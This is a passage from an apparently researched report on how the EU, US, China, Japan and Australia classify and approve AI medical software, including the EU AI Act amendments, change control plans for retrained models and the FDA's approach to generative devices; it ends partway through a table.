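In the EU, the manufacturer chooses the class by applying the MDR's rules, and the notified body checks the choice. If they disagree, a national authority decides. Under Rule 11, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if those decisions could lead to a serious deterioration in health or to surgery, and in class III if they could lead to death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors physiological processes is in class IIa, or IIb if dangerous changes in vital signs could put the patient at immediate risk. All other software is in class I.

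Under the EU's guidance on the rule, MDCG 2019-11, the class depends on both the seriousness of the illness and the software's part in the decision. Software that itself diagnoses a critical condition is in class III, while software that helps direct care, including by triage, is generally in class IIb. A triage tool for pneumothorax would therefore generally be in class IIb, although a literal reading of the rule might put it in class III because a large pneumothorax can kill. The certificate for Annalise Enterprise fits this approach.

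Rule 11 puts diagnostic software in the second-lowest of four classes by default, so Zhang and colleagues overstate the change when they write that it made most AI medical software high-risk. Its bigger practical effect was that many makers could no longer certify their own software, as they often could in class I under the old directive. The European Commission has proposed softening the rule, but the version described here is current law.

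The maker of a class IIb X-ray tool compiles a technical file covering the tool's intended purpose, design, risks and how the company controls them, software tests, instructions, and a plan for collecting data after sale. Zhang and colleagues note that the notified bodies have a joint questionnaire for AI devices, which gives companies some idea of what reviewers will ask.

The file must also contain a *clinical evaluation*, an assessment of whether the evidence supports the claimed benefit and an acceptable risk. For software, EU guidance divides this into three questions: whether the output has a sound link to the patient's condition, whether the program calculates it accurately, and whether it produces a useful result in the intended patients. A company can use its own studies, published research or data on an equivalent device. The MDR normally requires a new clinical investigation for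 implants and class III devices, but not for class IIb software.

Equivalence is harder to establish in the EU than in the US. EU rules require the two devices to match in their technical, biological and clinical characteristics, and the maker needs sufficient access to data about the other device. NeurocareAI could name Lunit's program as its predicate in the US without seeing Lunit's algorithm, but a company would struggle to base an EU clinical evaluation on a competitor's neural network that it could not examine.

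The notified body must assess the technical file of every class III device. For class IIb software, it may assess a sample that includes at least one representative device from each group of similar products. A certificate can therefore cover a program whose file the notified body has not fully assessed. After the first audit, auditors return at least once a year and must also make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

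The certificate is valid for up to five years. The MDR requires a public summary of the clinical evidence only for implants and class III devices. Anyone can read about the test behind Annalise Enterprise's five US findings in the FDA's summary, but EU law does not require the company to publish equivalent evidence for the product's 124 European findings.

### China: when AI software is in class III

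Under the NMPA's July 2021 classification guideline, not all medical AI in China falls in the highest risk class, although some reviews say it does. One of them, *Artificial intelligence in Chinese healthcare* (Wang, 2025), contrasts China with the US, where 96% of AI devices were in class II.

Zhang and Yan (2026) explain in *Approval of AI-Based Medical Devices in China From 2020 to 2025* that the guideline classifies software by the maturity of its algorithm and its role in clinical decisions. An algorithm has low maturity if it is not yet on the market or its safety and effectiveness are not fully established. Software with such an algorithm is in class III if it assists decisions, for example by identifying a lesion or suggesting treatment, and in class II if it only processes data or takes measurements for reference. For mature algorithms, the ordinary device catalogue determines the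 class.

China has approved AI devices in class II as well as class III. Zhang and Yan found 154 devices approved through June 30, 2025, with 123 in class III and 31 in class II. They searched a Chinese database of registered devices for AI-related terms and checked the results by hand, leaving out routine renewals but counting approvals of major changes.

Wang's claim may come from earlier lists. Wang counts 59 approvals by 2023 but elsewhere in the same review describes them as class III devices, so the count cannot show whether any class II devices were approved. Zhang and Yan found no class II approvals in 2020 or 2021, three out of 26 approvals in 2022, and seven out of 20 in the first half of 2025. The share may have risen because algorithms have matured or because companies are making more measurement tools, but the study cannot show which.

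Of the 123 class III devices, 116 relied mainly on a clinical trial, compared with only two of the 31 class II devices. Of the other class II devices, 21 were exempt from clinical evaluation and eight used a comparison with similar products. Zhang and colleagues list clinical trials as a requirement for both classes, which is inconsistent with these figures.

The exact totals are less certain. Zhang and colleagues report 126 class III approvals by December 2024, slightly more than the other study found six months later. A keyword search can also miss software whose registration does not mention AI. Neither problem is large enough to explain the 31 devices in class II or the gap in trial use. The study did not record how the trials were designed, so it is unclear how many followed patients forward in time and how many used stored images.

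A chest X-ray tool that flags pneumothoraxes assists a decision, so it would normally be in class III unless the NMPA regarded its algorithm as mature. The NMPA's Center for Medical Device Evaluation reviews the application, and if it succeeds, the maker receives a registration certificate valid for five years.

The file covers how the algorithm was developed as well as its accuracy. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (Liu and Yu, 2026) turns the NMPA's 2022 review guideline into a checklist. The maker must explain how it collected, cleaned and labeled its data, and show how performance changed as it added training data. If the model is a black box, the maker must analyze how accuracy varies with equipment, disease type and other factors. It must also provide a table linking each requirement to the design, code, tests and risks.

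Makers of imported software must consider whether differences in race, disease patterns and medical practice could affect performance. Liu and Yu applied their checklist to the NMPA's public report on a breast ultrasound program and found every item except the traceability table. Their article is broadly favorable to the NMPA's approach, and one of the institutions behind it belongs to United Imaging, which is tied for the most AI approvals in China.

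### Japan and Australia

Japan has four device classes, but its device law does not cover software that would fall in the lowest one, where failure would pose almost no risk to life or health. Diagnostic imaging software is usually in class II or III. A private body can certify a program only if the government has published a certification standard for that type of product. Otherwise the maker needs the health ministry's approval.

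Japan also approves some software in two steps. A maker can first sell its product with limited claims, based on evidence that its output is plausible and accurate, then apply for broader claims after collecting clinical data. This process is part of DASH for SaMD, a government program to speed up software reviews. Zhang and colleagues list the program among Japan's rules for AI.

In Australia, the class depends partly on who receives the result. Software for a condition that could kill without urgent treatment is in class III if it makes the diagnosis itself, and in class IIb if it only informs a health professional who makes the diagnosis. The same analysis of a chest X-ray would be in a higher class if an app sent the diagnosis straight to the patient. An Australian company or representative, called the sponsor, applies to enter the device in the national register, and the Therapeutic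 Goods Administration (TGA) can audit the application before it decides.

### Differences of judgment and differences of paperwork

The table shows what a maker of chest X-ray triage software would usually face. The times are legal limits or official targets, and most exclude periods when the regulator is waiting for the company.

| Market | Likely class | Who decides | Clinical evidence | Official review time |
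|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | II of three | FDA | Accuracy test on stored X-rays and comparison with a predicate | 90 days for 510(k); 120 for De Novo; 180 for premarket approval |
| European Union | IIb of four | Notified body | Clinical evaluation; new trial not normally compulsory | No overall limit in the MDR |
| China | III of three | NMPA | Usually a clinical trial | 90 working days for technical review, plus up to 60 after the company supplies missing material |
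| Japan | II or III of four | Health ministry after PMDA review, or a certification body | Depends on how new the product is | PMDA targets, about a year for a new kind of device |
| Australia | IIb (the EU's class names) | TGA | Clinical evidence, often from a foreign assessment | 255 working days if the TGA does the full conformity assessment |

China's NMPA places unproven algorithms that assist decisions in class III, which gets its strictest review, while the FDA considers special controls sufficient for triage software. Developers therefore usually need a clinical trial in China but only a test on stored images in the US. Australia treats software for patients as riskier than software for professionals, because a radiologist can catch a mistake that a patient would not.

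The FDA compares a device with its predicate, while an EU notified body examines whether the evidence supports the device's own benefits and risks. A file that meets one standard of proof may not meet the other. This difference matters more than the one between class II in the US and class IIb in the EU, which exists only because the EU divides its middle range in two.

Han and Ceross used 141,942 device records to test whether the systems assess risk by the same logic. They took seven factors from the EU rules, such as whether a device is implantable or invasive, and checked whether these helped a statistical model predict a device's class. When they extracted the factors in the same way for every market, the model's accuracy improved by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests that a device's EU class is a poor guide to its American or Chinese class. The result is weaker evidence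 about AI software, because factors such as implantability and sterility rarely distinguish one program from another.

Rules on local representatives, file formats, product codes and certificate renewals are mostly paperwork. They may help an authority find the responsible company, but they do not reflect different views of how dangerous a chest X-ray program is. Requests for local test data can be paperwork too, or they can be substantive. CXRDetectAI raised many more false alarms for pleural effusion on Fujifilm images than on Samsung images, so a regulator has good reason to want results from the machines its own hospitals use. If the maker already has those results, rearranging them to fit another country's template is extra work that produces no new evidence.

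## The EU AI Act and the reform of European device law

In the EU, makers of AI software will soon have to show much of their evidence under two laws, the MDR and the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689). The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, classes most AI-enabled devices as high-risk and gives their makers duties on top of those in the MDR. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties for devices by a year, to August 2028, and it is now debating a reform of device law that could replace them before they take effect.

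### How a device becomes high-risk

Article 6(1) of the AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it meets two conditions. The system must be a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law must require an outside body to assess the product before sale. Annex I includes the MDR and the in vitro diagnostic regulation (IVDR). Most diagnostic software needs assessment by such a body, known as a notified body, and is therefore automatically high-risk, the law firm Taylor Wessing concludes. Devices that their makers may certify themselves, such as some in class I, can fall outside this high-risk category.

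Annalise Enterprise meets both conditions because it is itself a device and its class, IIb, requires a notified body. A wristband sold purely for wellness is not a device, so Article 6(1) does not apply to it. Under this article, whether software is high-risk depends on how it is classified under the MDR, not on a separate assessment of how dangerous the algorithm is. If the EU moved a type of software down to class I, that software would normally stop being high-risk AI as well.

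The rules are less clear for AI inside a larger device. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment of July 2026, narrowed the definition of "safety component". AI that only assists users, improves performance or automates tasks for convenience no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A feature that arranges the buttons on an MRI console is now clearly excluded. A neural network that sharpens the images is harder to classify, because the maker may call it performance optimization, but a patient could be harmed if it erased a small tumor. The amendment's narrower definition does not affect software that is itself the device.

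### What the AI Act adds to the MDR

Many of the AI Act's duties resemble ones that device makers already have.

| Subject | Already in the MDR | What the AI Act adds |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Risks to patients and users | Risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination |
| Data | Clinical evidence for the intended purpose | Rules for training, validation and test data, including checks for bias and gaps |
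| Documentation | A technical file | More detail on the model and its development, in the same file |
| Logging | No general duty | Automatic records of events while the system runs |
| Human oversight | Instructions and safe design for users | A design that lets a person understand, override or stop the system |
| Performance and security | Reliable performance and IT security | Protection against AI-specific attacks, such as tampering with training data |
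| After sale | Monitoring and incident reports | A monitoring plan for the AI system, and reports of breaches of fundamental rights |

The rules on data are the most substantial addition. The MDR does not mention machine learning, and it requires adequate clinical evidence but has no rules on how a maker should choose its training images. The AI Act would require a European maker to look for and address gaps in its data, such as the shortage of Black patients in NeurocareAI's test.

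The maker keeps one technical file and does not need a second certificate. The notified body checks the AI requirements as part of the MDR assessment. The Act also lets companies cover AI risks in the risk and quality systems they already run, and Taylor Wessing advises them to do so.

The notified body, however, must qualify under both laws. The European Union's amendment temporarily lets bodies designated under the MDR assess AI systems if an authority has already checked certain aspects of their competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028. According to the amendment's preamble, this power lasts 18 months, so it would end about six months before the duties begin. On that reading, a maker whose notified body was still waiting for its designation in the summer of 2028 would have to find another body.

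### Section A and Section B

Annex I has two parts, and the political dispute was over which part should cover devices. For products under a law in Section A, the AI Act's duties bind the maker directly, alongside the product law. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft. The main ones classify the AI as high-risk, allow testing in real-world conditions and require the Commission to take the AI requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under the product law.

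If the EU moved medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, diagnostic AI would still be classified as high-risk, but its maker would have no specific duty to keep logs or check training data for bias until that duty was added to device law. Patients could have the same protection or much less, depending on which rules the Commission is required to write and by when.

### Two proposals in one month

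The AI Act took effect on August 1, 2024, and its requirements for high-risk AI were due to apply to medical devices from August 2, 2027. By 2025, the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were behind schedule, and member states were late in setting up the national authorities that would supervise those companies. The European Commission reported that its consultations had found problems that put the start of key provisions at risk.

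On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would amend many parts of the Act. It would keep devices in Section A, where the Act's duties apply to them directly, but those duties would start only once standards were available, or on August 2, 2028 at the latest. On December 16, the Commission proposed a reform of the MDR and IVDR that would move both to Section B, removing devices from the Act's direct duties.

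On March 26, 2026, Parliament voted to use the omnibus to move everything in Section A to Section B, according to the Portuguese institute IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*. Members wanted to prevent overlapping rules for products that already had their own safety laws, according to SCL's *European Parliament agrees position on AI Act changes*. Parliament also replaced the conditional start with a fixed date, August 2, 2028.

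The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to keep the two sets of requirements in parallel. Its negotiating paper (Council of the EU, 2026) listed the move to Section B among five political issues for a meeting with Parliament on April 28. That meeting failed, according to the European trade association for device makers, MedTech Europe (2026). Early on May 7, the negotiators reached a deal that kept devices in Section A and moved machinery to Section B. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) attributed the exemption for industrial AI to sustained pressure from Germany.

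Machinery makers received less than a full exemption. The enacted law requires the Commission to add AI requirements to the machinery regulation, and these must reflect the AI Act's rules on data, logging, oversight, quality management and incident reports. They must apply by August 2, 2028, the day the duties begin for devices. Machinery makers therefore have one law to follow instead of two, though it is not clearly easier to comply with.

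Parliament adopted the agreed text on June 16, replacing its March amendments (European Parliament, 2026), and the Council followed on June 29. The law was published on July 24, at what the law firm Garrigues called the very last minute (*The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*). It took effect on July 27, six days before the high-risk duties for other uses of AI, such as hiring, would have begun.

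### What the enacted text requires, and when

The amended Article 113 postpones the high-risk duties by one year, to August 2, 2028, for AI systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1) and Annex I, a category that includes devices. The old date of August 2026 applied to the uses in Annex III, a separate list of sensitive applications, although MedTech Europe's statement in June gave it as the date for devices.

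The rules for those uses are now due to apply from December 2, 2027, and a few devices may be on both lists. For example, Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients, and triage software can also be a medical device. Under the amendment, such a product follows the MDR's assessment procedure. The amendment has no express rule on which date applies, but on a literal reading the earlier one does.

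A company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. This exemption suits hardware better than frequently updated software. Makers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. The Act does not define "public authorities", so it is uncertain whether this deadline applies to software for public hospitals.

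After Parliament lost on Section B, device makers were left with a smaller remedy, the new Article 2(13). It lets the Commission limit specific AI Act duties for specific products if a law in Section A already gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. The final law requires the Commission to do this through delegated acts, which Parliament or the Council can veto, and to adopt them by August 2, 2027. Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes* had reported in May that the Commission would use implementing acts.

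The power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include risk management, data, logging, human oversight and quality systems. It does not cover the hospital's duties as a user of the system, or monitoring and incident reporting after sale. Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act, and can extend that by three. If the Commission adopts the act on the last day allowed, makers may not know until February 2028 which duties have been dropped, six months before the rest apply. Taylor Wessing advises preparing for both laws in full until then.

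The Commission must also publish guidance on how to apply the AI Act alongside product law by August 1, 2027, and on monitoring plans by September 2, 2027. Small companies get a shorter form for their technical documentation, which matters in an industry where about nine in ten firms are small or medium-sized.

### What the device reform would change

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) responds to complaints that the MDR is slow, costly and unpredictable. The Commission estimates that the proposal would save more than €3 billion a year. It did not carry out a formal impact assessment, arguing that its measures had no viable alternatives and that the law's objectives would stay the same.

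The reform would remove the five-year limit on certificates. The notified body would review each device periodically instead of recertifying it, and how closely it did so would depend on the device's risk. Some software would move to a lower class than under the current Rule 11. Any software that dropped to class I would normally need no notified body, and would also leave the AI Act's high-risk category, even if Annex I were not amended.

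For devices in classes IIa and IIb, notified bodies would examine fewer technical files. The proposal would let them assess one representative device for a group of similar products, for a wider category or for a company's entire portfolio, and would end routine checks of further files during later audits. Audits could be remote, and could take place every two years instead of every year if a company has no safety problems. Unannounced visits would need a specific cause.

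The reform would also make it easier for makers to supply clinical evidence, by widening the definition of clinical data and relaxing the strict conditions for relying on data from an equivalent device. A maker and its notified body could agree on a predetermined change control plan, as in the US. Makers would have 30 days instead of 15 to report less severe incidents, and expert panels could give breakthrough devices priority in review.

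The proposal moves the MDR and IVDR to Section B and lets the Commission set AI requirements within device law. Sebastian Fischer of TÜV SÜD, a large German testing company, told the regulatory specialists' society RAPS that the AI Act's requirements would in effect move into the safety and performance requirements in Annex I of the two device regulations.

### The positions of December 2026

The member states reacted warmly in the first half of 2026. The Council of the EU's progress report of June 5, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), recorded that several delegations supported a single framework for AI-enabled devices, with only limited application of the AI Act. Some wanted to expand the Commission's proposed powers to set AI requirements. Several were also wary of the combined effect of so many simplifications.

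This came a month after the Council had insisted on parallel requirements in the omnibus, but the two positions are easier to reconcile than they look. The omnibus amended machinery law to supply replacement rules but did not amend the MDR. The device reform rewrites the MDR, so it can supply such rules for devices.

The Council adopted its negotiating position, called a general approach, on December 8, 2026. The same day, TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, welcomed progress in the reform but warned of safety gaps from fewer independent tests and lower AI safety requirements (*Medizinprodukte*). Its criticism suggests that the governments now accept some loosening of the AI rules for devices, but does not show whether they accept the full move to Section B or a more limited version.

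Parliament's Committee on Public Health has approved revisions that largely follow the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The revisions probably keep the move to Section B, since the full Parliament voted for it in March. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on November 25 that Parliament was due to vote in December.

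| Text | Where it puts AI-enabled devices |
|---|---|
| AI Act as amended, in force since July 27, 2026 | Section A: direct duties from August 2, 2028 |
| Commission's device reform, December 2025 | Section B, with AI requirements set under device law |
| Parliament committee's position | Probably the same as the Commission's |
| Council's general approach, December 8, 2026 | Apparently lighter AI requirements than now; extent uncertain |

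Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a common text, so Section A remains the law.

### One route or two

In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, MedTech Europe argues that device law already provides the necessary checks on medical AI. For example, a company that makes AI software for finding cancer in tissue samples must already prove that the software is clinically valid, monitor it after sale and manage its safety throughout its life. The association argues that a separate procedure for the AI component would repeat this without adding a useful check. It applies the same reasoning to a glucose monitor with a built-in algorithm, because a wrong reading harms the patient in the same way whether the sensor or the algorithm caused it. The association maintains that a move to Section B would not reduce oversight, since the checks would take place under the MDR and IVDR.

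The argument about risk is persuasive, because a reviewer who looks at the algorithm apart from the sensor may miss how errors in one affect the other. The claim about a separate procedure is weaker, because the AI Act already places its checks inside the MDR assessment. Complying with both laws is still a real burden, because they use different terms for the same things, rely on two sets of standards, and require notified bodies to get a second designation.

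The preamble to the omnibus, which reflects the Council's success in the negotiations, sets out the case for keeping direct AI duties. AI carries specific risks, such as bias, unpredictable behavior and a lack of transparency, which the Act addresses and product laws may not. The Act also sets the same minimum for every sector. If each product law had its own version, the AI in a hospital's X-ray software could be held to a different standard from the AI in its lifts. Devices that left Section A before their own AI rules were ready would also have no specific AI requirements in the meantime, and the omnibus set a deadline for the machinery rules to prevent such a gap.

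TÜV-Verband is concerned about who checks devices. It proposes rewarding makers that have demonstrated high quality and safety with less testing and lower costs, rather than lowering testing requirements for everyone. Its concern is strongest where two parts of the reform combine. If a notified body examines the file of only one of a company's ten class IIb programs, and the AI Act imposes no direct duties for the other nine, an outside expert may never look at how the company chose their training data. The FDA found testing problems even among experienced companies when it refused the radiology exemption, which offers some support for this concern.

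Both associations have a financial interest, since MedTech Europe's members pay for assessments and TÜV-Verband's members sell them. Their disagreement over Section B would shrink if the reform followed the approach taken for machinery and required the Commission to write equivalent AI rules into device law by a fixed date. Manufacturers would then have the single route they want, and the AI requirements would survive. Merely allowing the Commission to write those rules would not guarantee this. The dispute over how many files a notified body should read would remain in either case.

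### Planning a product while the rules change

Suppose a European company began work in the fall of 2025 on a class IIb chest X-ray tool that it wanted to sell from the spring of 2028. The company knew the MDR's requirements throughout, but its view of the AI Act changed, as the table shows.

| Date | What the company could plan for | What it could not know |
|---|---|---|
| Early November 2025 | Full AI Act duties at launch, since they were to start in August 2027 | Which standards would prove compliance |
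| December 16, 2025 | A possible delay until August 2028 | Whether the duties would bind device makers directly at all |
| March 26, 2026 | Support in Parliament for a fixed start in August 2028 and for Section B | Whether the Council would agree |
| May 7, 2026 | A political deal on August 2028 and Section A | Whether formal adoption would come in time; the old dates were still law |
| July 27, 2026 | A binding start date of August 2, 2028 | Which duties the Commission would limit in 2027 |
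| December 8, 2026 | The same law | Whether the reform would move devices to Section B, and whether before or after August 2028 |

In late 2025 the law firm DLA Piper was still telling device makers to expect the AI Act's duties in August 2027, with a possible postponement. A company that took this seriously would have started designing logs and documenting its training data at once. Its competitors would have gained a year by waiting, but only because the legislators passed the postponement in time.

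If the company sells its first copy in May 2028, it can keep selling that version without meeting the AI Act's high-risk duties. If the notified body takes four months longer than expected, the first sale falls in September and the duties apply. The company therefore has a strong reason to launch early and then avoid major changes, even when a retrained model would work better for patients.

The reform could upset this plan again. If it takes effect before August 2028 and moves devices to Section B, the AI Act's direct duties will never apply to the tool. If it takes effect a year later, a company that launches in September 2028 will have to comply with the AI Act first and then with whatever AI rules the Commission writes into the MDR. Records of where the training images came from, and which patients they leave out, will probably be useful under either law. The company may have to redo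 paperwork that follows the AI Act's article numbers and forms.

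## Approval of algorithms that change and of generative models

Retraining a model changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so the new version may give a different answer for the same X-ray. The regulator reviewed test results only for the old version.

A retrained model can need regulatory permission again. In the US, a company must file a new 510(k) if a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change to the intended use, according to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The rule also covers intended improvements, because only testing can show whether they are improvements. The threshold is lower for devices with premarket approval, where any change that affects safety or effectiveness generally needs a supplementary application. Companies record smaller changes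 in their own quality systems.

### A plan filed with the device

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) moves this review to the original application for the device. The first plans appeared as early as 2020, before Congress gave them legal backing, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

The FDA's current guidance on change control plans for AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), applies to 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval applications. It has the same three parts and six worked examples as the December 2024 text (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

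Suppose a company sells a triage program for chest X-rays that raises too many false alarms for pleural effusion on images from Fujifilm machines, as CXRDetectAI did in its test. A hospital that uses those machines offers the company 20,000 old scans, and the company wants to retrain its model on them.

The *description of modifications* has to list this change before the FDA clears the original device. The FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the company can test, such as fewer false alarms for pleural effusion with no meaningful loss of sensitivity, and would not accept a general promise to "improve the algorithm". The company also states how often it will update the model, whether a person or the software makes the change, and whether every customer gets the same version or each hospital gets its own. The FDA will consider plans for software that updates itself, but it encourages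 companies to discuss them with the agency first.

Every change must stay within the intended use. One of the FDA's examples is a program that moves chest X-rays up the queue if a feeding tube looks misplaced. Its maker may retrain it to catch more misplaced tubes and extend it to more X-ray machines, because the plan lists both changes. The maker may not add pneumothorax detection, even if it is just as accurate, because the plan does not mention it.

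The *modification protocol* sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. The company must test the model on images that were not used to develop it, and these should generally come from several sites other than those that supplied the training data. The company can therefore train the model on the new hospital's scans, but it needs images from elsewhere to show that the retrained model works. It compares the retrained model with both the original and the latest version. If the retrained model misses a target set in advance because of the change itself, the company has to record the failure and keep the old version.

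Even a small departure from the protocol can mean that a company needs a new application. In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings but has to use a different reference standard than the one in its plan. The reference standard is the method for deciding which answer is correct. Because the plan no longer covers the change, the company needs a new application. The X-ray company would have the same problem if its protocol called for three radiologists to judge each test image but it could get only the hospitals' written reports.

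In the *impact assessment*, the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias against some patients, and explains how its tests will control those risks. It compares the device after each change with the unmodified device, then considers the changes together. For example, retraining the program to reduce false alarms and extending it to an older X-ray machine might each be harmless, but together they might make it miss faint effusions.

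The labeling should tell users that the device contains machine learning and has an authorized plan. After an update, it should describe the change, the current performance and the supporting data, for example in a version history. The company should not describe planned changes as if customers already had them, since a false statement on the label can make the device illegal to sell. The FDA also recommends a public summary of the planned changes and tests that leaves out trade secrets.

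A company that departs from its plan is generally selling an adulterated and misbranded device, and the FDA can ask a court to stop sales or seize the product. But the agency does not check each update before release. If the company later applies for a different change, the FDA asks for a summary of the updates made under the plan and does not intend to review their adequacy again. The safeguard therefore depends on the quality of the protocol and the company's honesty in following it.

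Congress requires a competitor that names the device as its predicate to compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not one updated under the plan. This keeps small unreviewed changes from accumulating along a chain of predicates, but the competitor may end up matching a version that hospitals no longer use.

### One retraining in four markets

With a plan in place, the X-ray company can release its retrained model in the US as soon as the model passes the tests. Without one, the company would probably need a new 510(k), because the change is meant to reduce false alarms and a shift in the model's threshold could also lower its sensitivity.

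The EU's MDR has no named counterpart to the PCCP. Notified bodies must have contracts and procedures for assessing changes to an approved design, so a company that retrains its algorithm reports this to its notified body, which decides how much to review. The MDR's transitional rules use "significant change" in a narrower sense. Under these rules, a device may stay on sale with a certificate from the old directives only if its design and intended purpose do not change significantly. The MDR also requires a new product identifier for software if a modified algorithm changes its original performance.

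The AI Act, which is due to bind device makers from August 2028, requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. This is a change that alters the purpose for which the system was assessed, or one that the maker did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the Act. Changes to a continually learning system do not count if the maker fixed them in advance and documented them in the technical file. A planned retraining could therefore need no new assessment under the AI Act but still have to go to the notified body under the MDR. The proposed device reform would close this gap by letting a maker and its notified body agree on a change plan.

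Japan has had a procedure for planned changes since 2020, called IDATEN (Improvement Design within Approval for Timely Evaluation and Notice). The maker asks the authorities to confirm its plan, carries out the planned tests, and notifies them before making the change. The authorities can stop a change that departs from the plan, a checkpoint that the FDA lacks. Without a confirmed plan, a maker normally needs approval to amend its existing authorization, unless the change is minor.

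Under its 2022 review guideline, China's NMPA normally treats a new network structure as a major update. An update that only adds training data is major if the model's results on the same test set show a statistically significant difference from those at the last registration. A major update needs *change registration*, in which the NMPA approves the new version before release. The company handles a minor update in its quality system and reports it with its next application. Zhang and colleagues described a somewhat stricter rule than the guideline's, writing that every update needs approval first.

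Under the Chinese test, a company has to wait for approval if retraining clearly reduces false alarms, but can release the update at once if retraining makes little difference. A large test set makes the wait more likely, because even a small improvement then becomes statistically significant. This result is awkward, but the rule is defensible because a significant change may also make the algorithm worse, and the regulator cannot know without reviewing it.

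Under these procedures, the same product can run three different software versions in different markets at once. In the table's example, the company finishes version 2 in January 2027 and version 3 in July, and has change plans in the US and Japan. A European notified body takes six months to assess each version, and the NMPA takes ten. These assessment times are invented, but the staggered releases follow from the rules.

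| Market | In use in March 2027 | In use in September 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Version 2 | Version 3 |
| Japan | Version 2 | Version 3 |
| European Union | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| China | Version 1 | Version 1 |

The Chinese hospitals in this example still get the false alarms that the company fixed in January. They also avoid any new errors in versions 2 and 3 that the company's tests missed. If the company finds a security flaw in September, it has to repair and test three versions. A study of the program in American hospitals that autumn would describe a model that has not been used on any patient in Europe or China.

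### Why generative models fit badly

A retrained triage program still does the same job, so its maker can count its right and wrong answers. A generative model that drafts radiology reports, such as the Harrison.ai software with a breakthrough designation, has no short list of possible outputs. It may leave out a fracture, place a tumor on the wrong side or describe a change since an earlier X-ray that was never taken. Two correct reports on the same image can also use entirely different words.

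The FDA's usual approach is to test software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. In a discussion paper of August 18, 2026, the agency acknowledged that for generative devices the range "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The same prompt can also produce different results on different occasions, so one correct answer is weaker evidence that later answers will be correct than it would be for a fixed program.

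The intended purpose is also harder to define, because a general model can do much more than any single purpose covers. A language model that explains test results can usually also suggest a diagnosis or a dose, and a patient may ask for one. The maker can restrict the model with instructions and filters, but then has to show that they still work during a long conversation with a worried or persistent user.

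Many device makers also build on a *foundation model*, a large general model that another company trained. The device maker may know little about the training data and may not control when the model changes. This makes a PCCP hard to write, because it has to specify changes and retraining methods that only the supplier knows. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) advises device makers to negotiate for a fixed version and advance notice of updates, but a supplier may eventually retire the version used in the cleared device.

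Whether the FDA has already authorized a generative device depends on what counts as one. In September 2026, a spokesperson for the federal health department told MedTech Dive that it had not. Innolitics cites UpDoc's software, cleared in December 2025, as an example of a device that includes a language model. Both accounts can be correct if the FDA classifies a device by the part that makes the medical decision. Innolitics describes the UpDoc product as a conversation wrapped around a fixed protocol, which means the model talks to the patient but does not choose the treatment.

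Other companies avoid seeking FDA authorization before sale. Dexcom added a generative feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 and said that its personalized wellness advice needed no submission to the agency, according to MedTech Dive. Limbic, whose AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioral therapy by phone, is in TEMPO, an FDA pilot that exempts companies from authorization before sale while they collect data from real use. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, said that because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig", most generative tools on the market stay at the edge of what the agency regulates.

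### The FDA's two axes and its exam for software

The FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* contains 26 questions and no rules. On its page for the paper, the FDA states that the document is neither draft nor final guidance and is not intended to change policy or set expectations for future applications.

The agency starts with a grid for judging risk. One axis measures how independently the software acts, from giving information to directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The other measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

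Innolitics describes several of the FDA's examples. Software that suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while software that advises a patient with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department ranks high, though both only give advice. Software that prescribes antibiotics without supervision for a confirmed strep infection ranks below software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke on its own. A maker cannot lower the rating by adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction. Software for patients may rank higher than the same software for doctors, because patients are less able to notice a mistake.

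Covington points out that the FDA did not connect the grid to device classes I to III, specify how much evidence each region requires, or explain which generative functions are devices. A company could agree with the agency on its product's position in the grid and still not know what to file or whether it needs a clinical study.

The FDA is considering a *competency-based* approach to evidence before sale, modeled loosely on how doctors qualify. Examiners cannot test a medical student on every possible patient, so the student takes exams and then works under supervision. The software would likewise go through *benchmarking* (a large set of standard tests outside patient care) and then *clinical confirmation* under more realistic conditions. The FDA would evaluate the finished device as the maker intends to deploy it, not the foundation model alone. The proposed tests fall into four groups.

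| Group | Examples of what testers would check |
|---|---|
| Safety | Whether the software recognizes emergencies without sending everyone to hospital, keeps to its task under pressure, and admits uncertainty |
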